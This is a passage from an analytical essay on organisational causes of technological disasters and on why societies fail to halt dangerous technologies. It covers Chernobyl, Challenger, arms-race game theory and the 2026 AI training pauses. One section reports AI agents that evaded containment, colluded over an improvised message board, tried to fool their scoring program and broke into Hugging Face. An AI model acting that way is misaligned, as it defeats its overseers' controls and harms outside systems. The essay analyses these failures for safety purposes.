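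In this example, the collapse might take a week after thirty years of erosion. People would have plenty of time to prevent it, but very little time to stop it once it started. The Human-choice account and the Feedback account can both describe this disaster correctly, the first starting from the erosion and the second from the collapse.

The collapse may also come well after people have lost control, or not at all. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence together with the permanent loss of any realistic way to restore it. By that definition, people who depend on AI lose control for good only once they can no longer take back the work, and they may not notice when that happens. Christiano imagines military leaders who find out only when they give an order and their automated forces ignore it.

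## What do organisations contribute to technological disasters?

The bankers in Vredenburgh's comparison made many decisions that each looked safe but together left a system that a single shock could bring down. Sociologists have studied how organisations get into this position with reactors, weapons and spacecraft, and disagree about whether good management can prevent it.

### Normal accidents

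The sociologist Charles Perrow published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He argued that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however well people run them. These systems have interactive complexity, meaning their parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. They also have tight coupling, meaning each event leads quickly to the next and leaves little time to think.

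At Three Mile Island in March 1979, workers cleaning a filter accidentally stopped the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left their valves closed after maintenance. The reactor shut down automatically, but its fuel kept giving off heat. The pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and then jammed open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A gauge led the operators to think the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

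Nobody had foreseen that a filter, some closed valves and a misleading light could combine like this, which is what Perrow meant by complexity. The coupling was tight because hot fuel keeps heating up while the operators work out what is wrong. In a car factory, by contrast, a manager can stop the assembly line, and a fault in the paint shop has no effect on the engines.

Perrow thought managers could not fully solve this problem. A complex system needs operators who are free to improvise, but if it is also tightly coupled, it needs strict rules that everyone follows without discussion. Adding backups helps, but each backup is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow sorted technologies by comparing their potential for catastrophe with the cost of the alternatives. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restrict some other technologies, and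 tolerate but improve chemical plants and airliners. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) is therefore wrong to claim that he never considered whether accidents might cost less than redesigning a technology.

A prediction that an accident will happen "sooner or later" is very hard to refute, because even a dangerous plant may run for decades without one, just as the nuclear powers survived their close calls.

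### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow's theory, including American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. On a carrier, a very young crew lands jets on a moving deck among fuel and weapons, sometimes about one a minute, yet serious accidents are rare.

The Berkeley group credited independent backups, constant training and leaders who put safety ahead of output. Orders come from the top in routine operations, but in an emergency authority shifts to the person who understands the problem, and even a junior sailor on an aircraft carrier can stop a landing. This partly answers Perrow's objection that an organisation cannot be both strict and flexible. But nobody can practise a nuclear war the way carrier crews practise thousands of landings and learn from their mistakes.

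The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear command in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose a case that should have favoured the Berkeley group, because the armed forces had plenty of money, strict discipline and every reason to prevent an accident, and no accidental nuclear war had happened. He still found many close calls in the declassified records, and some of them began with safety measures. For example, the Air Force kept a bomber flying near its warning radar in Greenland to check whether any sudden loss of contact meant an attack. In 1968 one of these bombers crashed nearby with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the radar base, the crash could have been mistaken for an attack.

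Sagan also found that units hid mistakes or reported them as successes, which made the mistakes harder to learn from. He concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better, although it could not easily explain why none of the close calls had led to war. La Porte replied that his group had never claimed that good organisations avoid every accident. Sagan's evidence weakens the stronger claim that discipline and money are enough to prevent accidents.

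### How NASA got used to damage

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the rubber rings sealing the joint were cold and stiff.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan showed that engineers had known since 1981 about damage to the O-rings that sealed the shuttle's booster joints. The design allowed for no damage, but when the engineers found some, they analysed it, decided that the joint still had a safety margin, and approved the next flight. After that flight returned safely, they came to expect such damage and judged somewhat worse damage against the new standard. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that the people involved mostly followed the rules. They filed the reports and held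 the reviews, and each decision was reasonable given the previous one.

The evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised NASA to wait for warmer weather. They could not prove that the cold was dangerous, partly because they showed temperatures only for flights with damaged sealing rings, and one of those flights had been warm. NASA managers challenged the advice, and the company's managers withdrew it. The official inquiry later compared all the flights and found damaged rings on all four launches with joints at 17°C or colder, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones.

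This process resembles positive feedback, because each success makes the next risk easier to accept. It took more than four years, and people could have stopped it before any launch.

### The reactor at Chernobyl

Three months later, a Soviet reactor in Ukraine exploded. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, an industry summary, two workers died that night and another 28 of radiation sickness within weeks. Estimates of later deaths vary enormously.

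In most Western reactors, water both cools the fuel and slows the neutrons enough for them to split more nuclei. If the water boils away, the reaction weakens. The Chernobyl reactor used graphite to slow the neutrons, and its cooling water absorbed some of them. More power turned more water into steam, the steam absorbed fewer neutrons than the water had, and the extra neutrons raised the power again.

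Other effects outweighed this positive feedback in normal operation, but its strength depended on how people ran the reactor. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, explains that a new core contained fixed neutron absorbers, which the designers let plants remove as the fuel burned. In a core with well-used fuel, losing all the water would have added four to five times the reactivity needed to take a steady reactor past the point where delayed neutrons stop slowing the reaction. The design documents wrongly said that steam would weaken the reaction.

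Because of another defect in the control rods, an emergency shutdown could briefly increase the power at the bottom of the core. Each rod had a length of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons, with water beneath the graphite when the rod was fully raised. The increase came as the rod began to drop and the graphite pushed out this water. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

Staff planned to test whether a turbine that was still spinning after losing its steam could power the cooling pumps until emergency generators started.

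| Time | What happened | What drove it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April, 14:00 | Staff blocked the emergency cooling system, and the reactor ran for about 11 hours without it | A decision |
| 26 April, 00:28 | Power fell to 30 megawatts during a switch between control systems | Unknown |
| By about 01:00 | Operators had raised nearly all the rods but reached only 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700 | Decisions |
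| 01:23:04 | They began the test, and four of the eight pumps slowed, which left more steam in the core | A decision, then feedback |
| 01:23:40 | They pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the rods began to drop | A decision, then feedback |
| Seconds later | Power surged and explosions destroyed the reactor | Feedback |

The operators had to raise so many rods because xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the fuel while the reactor ran at reduced power. Each rod they raised strengthened the steam feedback and left less absorber available to stop a surge. The rules required them to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core. They thought this number mattered for balancing the power across a very large core, and nobody had told them that it also affected the steam feedback. The computer took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the number and was about 50 metres from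 the controls.

Abandoning the test when the power fell was probably the operators' best chance to prevent the accident, but they changed the plan on the spot instead.

### From operator error to safety culture

Soviet experts explained the Chernobyl accident to an international meeting in Vienna in August 1986. They put most of the blame on operators who had broken the rules, and the first international report, the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), or INSAG-1, relied heavily on their account. That explanation also suited the Western nuclear industry. According to Nuclear Engineering International, industry representatives also emphasised human error as they tried to convince the public that such an accident could not happen in their own countries.

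The Soviet experts had not mentioned the defect in the rods. Some foreign analysts then found that steam alone did not easily account for the size of the power surge, and proposed the rods as another mechanism. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. By 1992 several of the original charges had been discredited.

| What INSAG-1 said in 1986 | What INSAG-7 said in 1992 |
|---|---|
| The rules forbade running below 700 megawatts | No such rule existed, though it should have |
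| An operator's mistake caused the fall in power | The cause is unknown |
| Blocking the emergency cooling system broke the rules | The chief engineer had authorised it, and it did not affect the accident |
| An automatic shutdown that the operators blocked would have saved the reactor | Procedure required them to block it, and it might only have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| The operators left too few rods in the core | True, but the plant's design made this hard to see and its instructions did not explain the danger |

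INSAG-7 still severely criticises the operators for changing the test while the reactor was in a state nobody had analysed. But it gives more weight to the design and to what it calls safety culture, the attitudes and practices that make an organisation put safety first. A 1975 accident at a Leningrad reactor had shown a similar weakness, but the staff at Chernobyl never learned what caused it. Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered the rod defect in 1983. The chief designer told other plants and promised changes but never made them, apparently because people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise.

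The later report, INSAG-7, is also open to dispute. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, argued in Nuclear Engineering International that it was wrong about where the water began to boil. He had an obvious interest in moving blame from the operators to the designers. INSAG-7 doesn't identify exactly what started the surge. It names several weaknesses that could each have caused a similar accident, and argues that it hardly matters which of them was the actual cause.

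Chernobyl was complex and tightly coupled, as Perrow's theory requires, but it is a poor example of an accident that good management could not have prevented, because engineers had found the rod defect and knew how to correct it. Vaughan's account of Challenger, in which people learned to live with warnings, fits Chernobyl much better. In both cases, warnings also failed to reach people who needed them. The senior NASA officials who made the final decision to launch did not know that the engineers had first advised against it, and much of what designers and other plants had learned was never passed on to Chernobyl's operators.

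### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The same questions arose after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, during a test of how well they could attack software. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, without internet access.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that program worked, although they already had answers it would have accepted. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while others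 refused.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and the company's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), let readers compare the agents' actions with those of OpenAI's staff.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left one another messages and reached the internet | One team noticed some of this late in the month |
| 27 June | Explored OpenAI's research network | After an alert, on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
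| 4–7 July | Overloaded a shared service until it failed | Blocked the weaknesses they had found and restarted testing |
| 8–13 July | Found a new way out and broke into Hugging Face | Ran the tests without the monitors they used elsewhere |
| 19–20 July | Gained control of part of OpenAI's research network | Responded to an alert, stopped the tests and made the connection to Hugging Face |

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. This is a sensible way to test ability, but it makes outside barriers and monitoring more important. The company had a system that checks agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the instructions and software it normally gives customers' agents could make them over 100 times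 less likely to compromise systems outside their task. OpenAI produced both figures after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

Chan and colleagues are among those who think a system escaped. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone will not prevent a repeat. The best evidence for their view is that the agents, unlike a reactor, looked for ways around their controls. When staff closed one route, the agents found another within days.

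The message board also had a positive feedback loop, in which useful messages attracted agents who added more useful messages. More than 50 agents joined within hours of the first post. But the agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and much of the later growth came when the company started new batches on 10 and 11 July. Activity dropped sharply once many runs ended. The loop was strong enough to do serious harm, but it depended on a supply of agents that OpenAI controlled.

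The other reading is that an organisation failed. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blames the company for neglecting basic engineering practice. She thinks that talk of autonomous machines helps it avoid responsibility and makes its products look powerful. She goes too far in saying that good practice would have perfectly prevented the incident, because the agents exploited previously unknown weaknesses. But the company's own timeline strongly supports her main point. Staff investigating on 27 June identified the message board, yet the leaders handling the failure on 5 July did not know it existed.

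These readings are compatible. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of the models' earlier cheating and unauthorised communication, so its own methods partly caused the behaviour that later defeated its controls. The Foundation for American Innovation's label of "normal accident" fits the unexpected way separate tests interacted through a shared service, but it fits the two months of warnings less well.

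Nobody outside OpenAI has checked the organisational part of the account. Wijk and colleagues studied the agents' behaviour, mostly from 7 to 13 July, and did not cover OpenAI's investigation or planned changes. The first account of Chernobyl, in 1986, also came from people with an interest in what it concluded. OpenAI has admitted more fault than the Soviet experts did, but outsiders cannot tell why its staff let the test continue in June.

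OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff therefore have to establish that continuing is safe, whereas engineers before the Challenger launch had to prove that flying was dangerous. The new rule should help when there is little time to argue, but it may also produce many false alarms, and it will protect people only if managers accept the disruption of stopping.

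### Risk from structure

People usually sort the dangers of AI into accidents, in which a system does something its makers did not intend, and misuse, in which somebody uses it to do harm. In their 2019 essay *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that both categories focus on the last person or machine in a chain of events. They added a third category, structural risk, which comes from the conditions that make a harmful outcome likely, such as competition, weak regulation or a shift in military power.

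For example, better sensors and AI analysis might make missile submarines easier to find. Governments could then start to fear losing their weapons in a surprise attack, and Schelling's model shows why this fear would make war more likely. This could happen even if the equipment worked as designed and no government misused it, so training the operators better would not reduce the danger.

The category of organisational causes can become too broad, because almost every event has a background that somebody could blame. It is most useful when different people in the same position would probably have done much the same. Chernobyl fits this description fairly well. INSAG-7 describes a regulator too weak to resist pressure for production, and the same faulty design at other plants. The evidence for OpenAI is weaker. Competition may have encouraged the company to restart testing quickly, but the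 company's reports don't show this.

A disaster can therefore have both a physical feedback and an institutional cause. Suppose a plant puts its reactor into an unstable state one year in ten, and feedback turns one in five of those years into a disaster. The risk is 2 percent a year. Either removing the feedback or keeping the reactor out of the unstable state would eliminate all of that risk. The risk can't be divided between the two causes, because each would account for 100 percent of it.

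The causes can also work at very different speeds. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses a method from safety engineering that treats an accident as a failure of control. Whoever is in control needs accurate information, a correct understanding of the process and enough time to act. At Chernobyl the final surge took seconds, so the operators had almost no time. But the number of rods in the core had also been too low for several hours the day before. Even a slow computer could have warned them then if the plant had displayed its result at the controls and somebody had explained what it meant.

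After the accident, Soviet engineers weakened the steam feedback in the remaining reactors of this type by adding extra absorbers and using more enriched fuel. The reactors had contained similar absorbers when they were new.

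## If people build the technology, why can they not simply stop?

A government or company considering giving up a powerful technology often worries that a rival will profit. It may want to stop but carry on because it expects others to. Soviet engineers could make their remaining reactors safer after Chernobyl without this worry. The human-choice account has to explain why people who are free to stop so often don't.

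### Does technology follow its own logic?

One answer is that people were never really free to stop, because technology develops by its own logic. This is the strong form of the technological determinism that Jedlička finds in the gradual accounts of AI risk. In a weaker form, society also influences technology, but less than technology influences society.

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul came close to the strong form in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954. He used "technique" to mean the most efficient method of doing anything, whether in an office, an army or a factory. Ellul argued that once people can measure which of two methods works better, they no longer really choose between them, because a manager who picks the better one is only confirming what the measurement has already settled.

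Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) describes two ways this might happen, neither of which requires a machine with a will of its own. A machine works only in the right surroundings, so people who wanted cars also had to build roads, refineries and traffic courts. People also adjust their aims to suit the equipment they already have, which Winner called reverse adaptation. For example, an electricity company with spare power stations may advertise to get its customers to use more electricity.

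From the 1980s, many scholars objected that technology looks much less inevitable when its history is studied closely. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker studied the early bicycle. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled model because it was fast and risky, while women and older riders wanted something they wouldn't fall off. Makers tried many designs before the low bicycle became standard. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) gives another example: water mills were more reliable and efficient than early steam engines, but factory owners could put steam engines in towns, where there were plenty of poor people to hire. The historian Alex Roland, whom Jedlička cites, says that a new technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

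Most specialists now hold some version of the view that society shapes technology. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) argues that hardly anyone else does. Its main example is the US senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to tax the rich and shorten the working week in response to AI, but describes AI as something that happens to society from outside.

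The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now leads work on safety and governance at Google DeepMind, proposed a middle position in 2015. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he says the two camps disagree partly because they study different scales. Scholars who follow one invention for a few years see people arguing, making mistakes and changing their minds. Those who look at centuries see unplanned trends, such as faster transport and greater energy use. Dafoe compares the second group to someone who notices that the sea rises when the Moon is overhead. Experts on wind and ripples would be wrong to dismiss the pattern but could fairly ask what causes it.

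### Competition forces people through the door

Dafoe's answer is military and economic competition. Any group can ignore a new technology, but if one group uses it and becomes richer or stronger, the others eventually have to adopt it too or lose land, customers or independence to that group. After enough time, nearly every surviving society has the technology, and it looks as if nobody had a choice. Leaders can also foresee this and adopt the technology before anyone attacks them, so the pressure exists even in peacetime.

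Japan is his main example. Its Tokugawa rulers, who took power in the early seventeenth century, gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. Japan kept largely to itself for about two hundred years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, showed what his cannon could do, and promised to return with more ships. Within fifteen years, a revolution brought in a government determined to copy Western industry.

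Dafoe goes too far when he says Japan forgot how to make firearms. Villagers kept many old guns to scare animals off their crops, and some lords still ran gunnery schools. But Japan did fall far behind, and it could do so safely because the sea protected it. The case also shows how slowly competition can work. It took about two hundred years here, and a country that held back a dangerous AI system for even a tenth of that time would have twenty years to make it safe.

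Some broader evidence supports Dafoe's mechanism. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of technology because they fear attack or coercion. That explains why countries take up useful inventions, but it doesn't mean they will take up every dangerous one. Dafoe's own theory predicts that people can refuse a technology when they lose little by refusing.

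### A race in numbers

Suppose two countries can each either stop work on a dangerous technology or race to build it. If both stop, they can develop it later, slowly and safely, which is worth 5 to each. A country that races alone gets 6, and the one it leaves behind loses 4. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each gets 1 on average. But their haste creates a 10 percent risk of a disaster in which each would lose 20, which lowers the average by 2, to −1.

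| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 5, 5 | −4, 6 |
| **A races** | 6, −4 | −1, −1 |

If B stops, A gets 6 by racing and 5 by stopping. If B races, A gets −1 by racing and −4 by stopping. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get −1, although each would have got 5 if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Complete trust was enough to prevent war in Schelling's model of surprise attack, but it isn't enough here, because each side does better by racing even if it is sure the other will stop.

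Convincing both governments that the technology is more dangerous may not help. If the risk of disaster were 30 percent, racing together would be worth −5, which is worse than being left behind. A country would now stop if it were sure its rival would race. But it would still rather race alone than stop together, so each side has a reason to seem determined to race and hope that the other stops first.

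A small change in the payoffs has a larger effect. Suppose other countries would cut trade with any country that raced alone, lowering the value of racing alone from 6 to 4. A country that expects its rival to stop will now stop too. If it thinks the rival will stop with probability t, stopping is worth 5t − 4(1 − t) and racing is worth 4t − (1 − t), so stopping is better when t is above 75 percent. If the payoff for being left behind were −2 instead of −4, the threshold would be 50 percent.

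That level of confidence is harder to reach with several rivals. If three rivals are each 90 percent likely to stop, and they decide independently, the chance that all three stop is only 73 percent. If a single racer is enough to leave a country behind, a country that would trust any one of these rivals alone should race when it faces all three.

Verification can deter cheating even without sanctions. Suppose inspectors have a probability d of catching a secret programme early enough for the other side to join the race. Cheating is worth 6 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails, so its average value is 6 − 7d. This is less than the 5 a country gets by complying when d is above one in seven, so fairly poor inspections would be enough. If winning were worth 12, d would have to be above about 54 percent. Inspections therefore have to be much better when a country thinks the winner will dominate the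 loser, as some governments think about AI. They don't deter cheating if they find it too late for the other side to catch up.

The first nuclear race shows how much information can matter. Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in August 1939 warned that a powerful new bomb was possible and hinted that Germany was interested. The letter helped to start the American bomb project, but Germany, as Technology and Society notes, never made a sustained effort, so the Americans were racing a country that had largely dropped out. By late 1944 Allied investigators knew that Germany had no bomb, yet almost everyone on the project kept working, with the physicist Joseph Rotblat a rare exception. A model with two players and one decision leaves out the staff, budget and possible uses that the project had acquired by then.

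### Do researchers assume that nobody can stop?

Cremer and Kemp accuse the study of existential risk of assuming technological determinism. They say its best-known books treat dangerous technologies rather like asteroids, as threats from outside politics, so researchers ask how to survive AI or engineered viruses but rarely who funds them. For example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom conjectured that people will eventually acquire every important basic capability unless technological development stops altogether. The philosopher Toby Ord ranked AI as the greatest existential risk of the next hundred years, but recommended researching how to make it safe rather than delaying it.

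Cremer and Kemp accept that the argument from competition is more sophisticated, but say it leads to the same neglect of bans and moratoriums. The usual alternative is to speed up protective technologies so that they arrive before dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp find it strange to consider this easier than a ban, since it requires predicting which inventions will be dangerous and adjusting the speed of research worldwide. Dafoe largely shares this doubt. He likes the idea of developing protections first, and notes that someone could have invented the seatbelt before the car, but says it is very hard both to find two workable paths and to foresee where each one leads.

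Their main historical counterexample is weather modification. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supply routes. A 1976 treaty banned the hostile use of such methods, and research seems to have declined. This is good evidence against strict determinism but weak evidence against Dafoe's argument, because extra rain on supply routes was never likely to decide a war, and countries lost very little by giving it up.

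The best reply to Cremer and Kemp comes from Dafoe, who was answering critics who say that talk of inevitable AI takes away citizens' power to choose. He says that people who want to change history need to know where pressure will work, or they will waste their effort where competition quickly undoes it. This reply is persuasive as long as researchers treat competition as something people can change. For example, an arms race between two governments that cannot inspect each other might stop if inspection became possible.

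The charge that this field simply assumes stopping is impossible is also out of date. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a prominent organisation in the field, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. No leading company stopped, which suggests that asking is not enough.

Cremer and Kemp's criticism fits some AI companies better. Lawfare quotes Anthropic's description of itself as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is "coming regardless", companies concerned with safety should be among the leaders. Whether it is coming regardless depends partly on Anthropic, because every strong new competitor makes powerful AI more likely to arrive soon.

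### When people did stop

**The ozone layer.** Refrigerators and spray cans once released chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Two chemists warned of the damage in 1974, British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987. A few companies made most of the gases, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. The treaty also gave countries reasons to join. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 rich members helped poorer ones pay for the switch.

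The Montreal Protocol has lasted, and every member of the United Nations has joined it. Countries have phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. In 2018 scientists discovered that emissions of one banned gas were rising again, and they later used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell. Cheating was hard to hide because anyone with the right instruments could detect the emissions from another country.

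**Recombinant DNA.** In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because they might create a dangerous germ. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of the pause with safety rules that required stronger precautions for riskier work. The US government made similar rules a condition of its research grants, then relaxed them as the feared accidents failed to happen.

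Few laboratories could do the recombinant DNA experiments that scientists paused before the Asilomar conference, most of those laboratories depended on public money, and almost no industry existed to object. The pause lasted seven months, about as long as the scientists had intended. Asilomar is therefore a good model for pausing research to write safety rules, but a poor one for giving up a technology.

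President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The United States already had nuclear weapons, its generals considered germs unreliable, and his advisers feared that cheap biological weapons would mainly help weaker enemies. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned countries from developing or stockpiling such weapons, but it did not provide for inspections.

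The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. More than 180 countries now belong to the treaty, but it still has no inspectors.

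The breach shows how badly a ban can fail when rivals cannot check on each other. As far as anyone knows, the United States still kept to its decision, because it could deter an attack without biological weapons of its own and so lost very little by falling behind in this race.

**Heritable genome editing.** Changes to an embryo's DNA can pass to all its descendants. An international meeting of scientists declared in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and had broad public support. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In a 2020 survey of 96 countries with relevant policies, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none clearly permitted it.

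He Jiankui broke the rule against making gene-edited babies, but nobody raced to follow him. Doctors need licences and hospitals, most couples can avoid passing on a disease by screening their embryos, and no country grows stronger by having a few edited babies. This restraint may weaken if the method becomes safer or more profitable. By 2025, American start-ups were raising money to develop the method.

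### The AI pauses of 2026

AI seems to offer a larger reward than any of those technologies did, but the leading AI companies still stopped some of their work in 2026.

| 2026 | What the company held back | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| By early September | Anthropic paused some reinforcement learning | Agents in tests had taken unauthorised action online |
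| September | OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models | A model had got round safeguards and reached the internet |
| November | Anthropic postponed initial training of its next leading model until at least January | To improve safety and security |

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes Anthropic's pause as a response to the same kind of problem that had led OpenAI to pause. OpenAI later said that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese news report. No treaty or inspector had forced the company to pause.

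Anthropic's November decision is stronger evidence of free choice, because Dario Amodei, its chief executive, says no security incident prompted it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to making them safer, and is moving more than 100 other employees. The company has also fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems. Amodei says he will extend the delay if this work has not progressed enough by January.

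Still, six weeks is a small sacrifice, and smaller research projects continue. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Investors didn't seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose 16 percent on the day of the announcement, although a broker's recommendation and the company's entry into a major share index that day may explain much of the rise. None of this shows what either company would do if a rival were about to overtake it permanently.

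### Amodei's proposal

Amodei changed his emphasis during 2026. In January, he called humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, since the risk depends on what developers and governments do.

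These statements are compatible because Amodei treats the arrival of powerful AI as settled, but not how dangerous it will be. According to Diario TI, he still thinks that stopping altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Amodei, himself one of the competitors, is making Dafoe's argument about competition.

In November he proposed a US law that would apply only to the leading companies. They would have to assess the risks before training a new model, using it internally, or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models and could block dangerous ones. Independent assessors would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors do. Companies could train or release models above certain levels of ability only if their safeguards had improved to match.

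The law would also slow the feedback loop in AI research. For 60 to 90 days after a company finished a much more capable model, it could use the model for safety work but not to develop the next one. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day version.

The waiting period works like delayed neutrons in a reactor, because it lengthens each cycle without lowering the reproduction number. Amodei compares it to control rods, which do lower that number. Suppose a generation of AI takes six months to build. Waiting 14 days would lengthen the cycle by about 8 percent, and waiting 90 days would lengthen it by about half. If the reproduction number were above 1, progress would still run away, but more slowly. People would have more time to notice a problem, but they would still need a way to stop it.

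OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, answered with a proposal on the same day. They want to limit how far AI may surpass human intelligence and to raise the limit as safety methods improve. To track progress, they suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But the Chinese edition of UA.News' article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits companies calculate perplexity differently. Those differences would make it hard to tell whether a rival was cheating. Amodei's assessors would help more, since they could see a company's work from the inside. OpenAI's plan doesn't explain what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

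### Who could make everyone slow down?

Two companies that want to slow down may not be allowed to agree to do so. Competition law treats a deal between rivals to hold back their products as a possible cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A government rule that applied to every company would avoid this problem. It would also deal with the prisoner's dilemma directly, because the law would stop any company from gaining by racing alone.

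Critics suspect that AI laboratories have other motives for supporting a slowdown. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to shape regulation to suit itself. A slowdown could also save the laboratories money, since each new model costs more than the last. These are reasons to check the details of a law, particularly which smaller companies it covers, but they don't show that the danger is invented. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, who opposes a slowdown, also has a financial interest, because fewer new models would mean fewer orders for chips.

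The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a more serious objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic says it competes at the front so that other companies will copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz replies that its success also encourages them to race towards superintelligence, and that even its own practices are badly inadequate. He adds that a company could set a good example from second place. Anthropic's delay partly tests this claim, because if the company can accept falling six weeks behind, it has less reason to insist on leading.

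The US government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce it. Outside auditors could provide some of the verification that the race model requires, but a company that expected to win the race could leave the accord. Trump had responded sceptically to the calls for a slower pace, and said around the same time that he would never "stifle" AI.

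That resistance may not last. Lotz reports that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that demands for new restrictions are growing. So far, the states have led on AI regulation. Amodei wants any federal law to let them go further, so that a weak national rule would not override stronger state laws.

An American law would not bind China, so Amodei wants the two countries to coordinate on safety while the United States keeps its export controls on advanced chips. This combination makes some sense in the race model, because the United States risks less by pausing if China is slower to catch up. But the controls also give China a reason to suspect that any agreement would lock in an American lead.

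On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced regular talks with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents. The announcement set no limit on training. Each government will learn a little about what the other is building by hearing about its accidents, but much less than an inspector would.

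## What difference does it make which account people believe?

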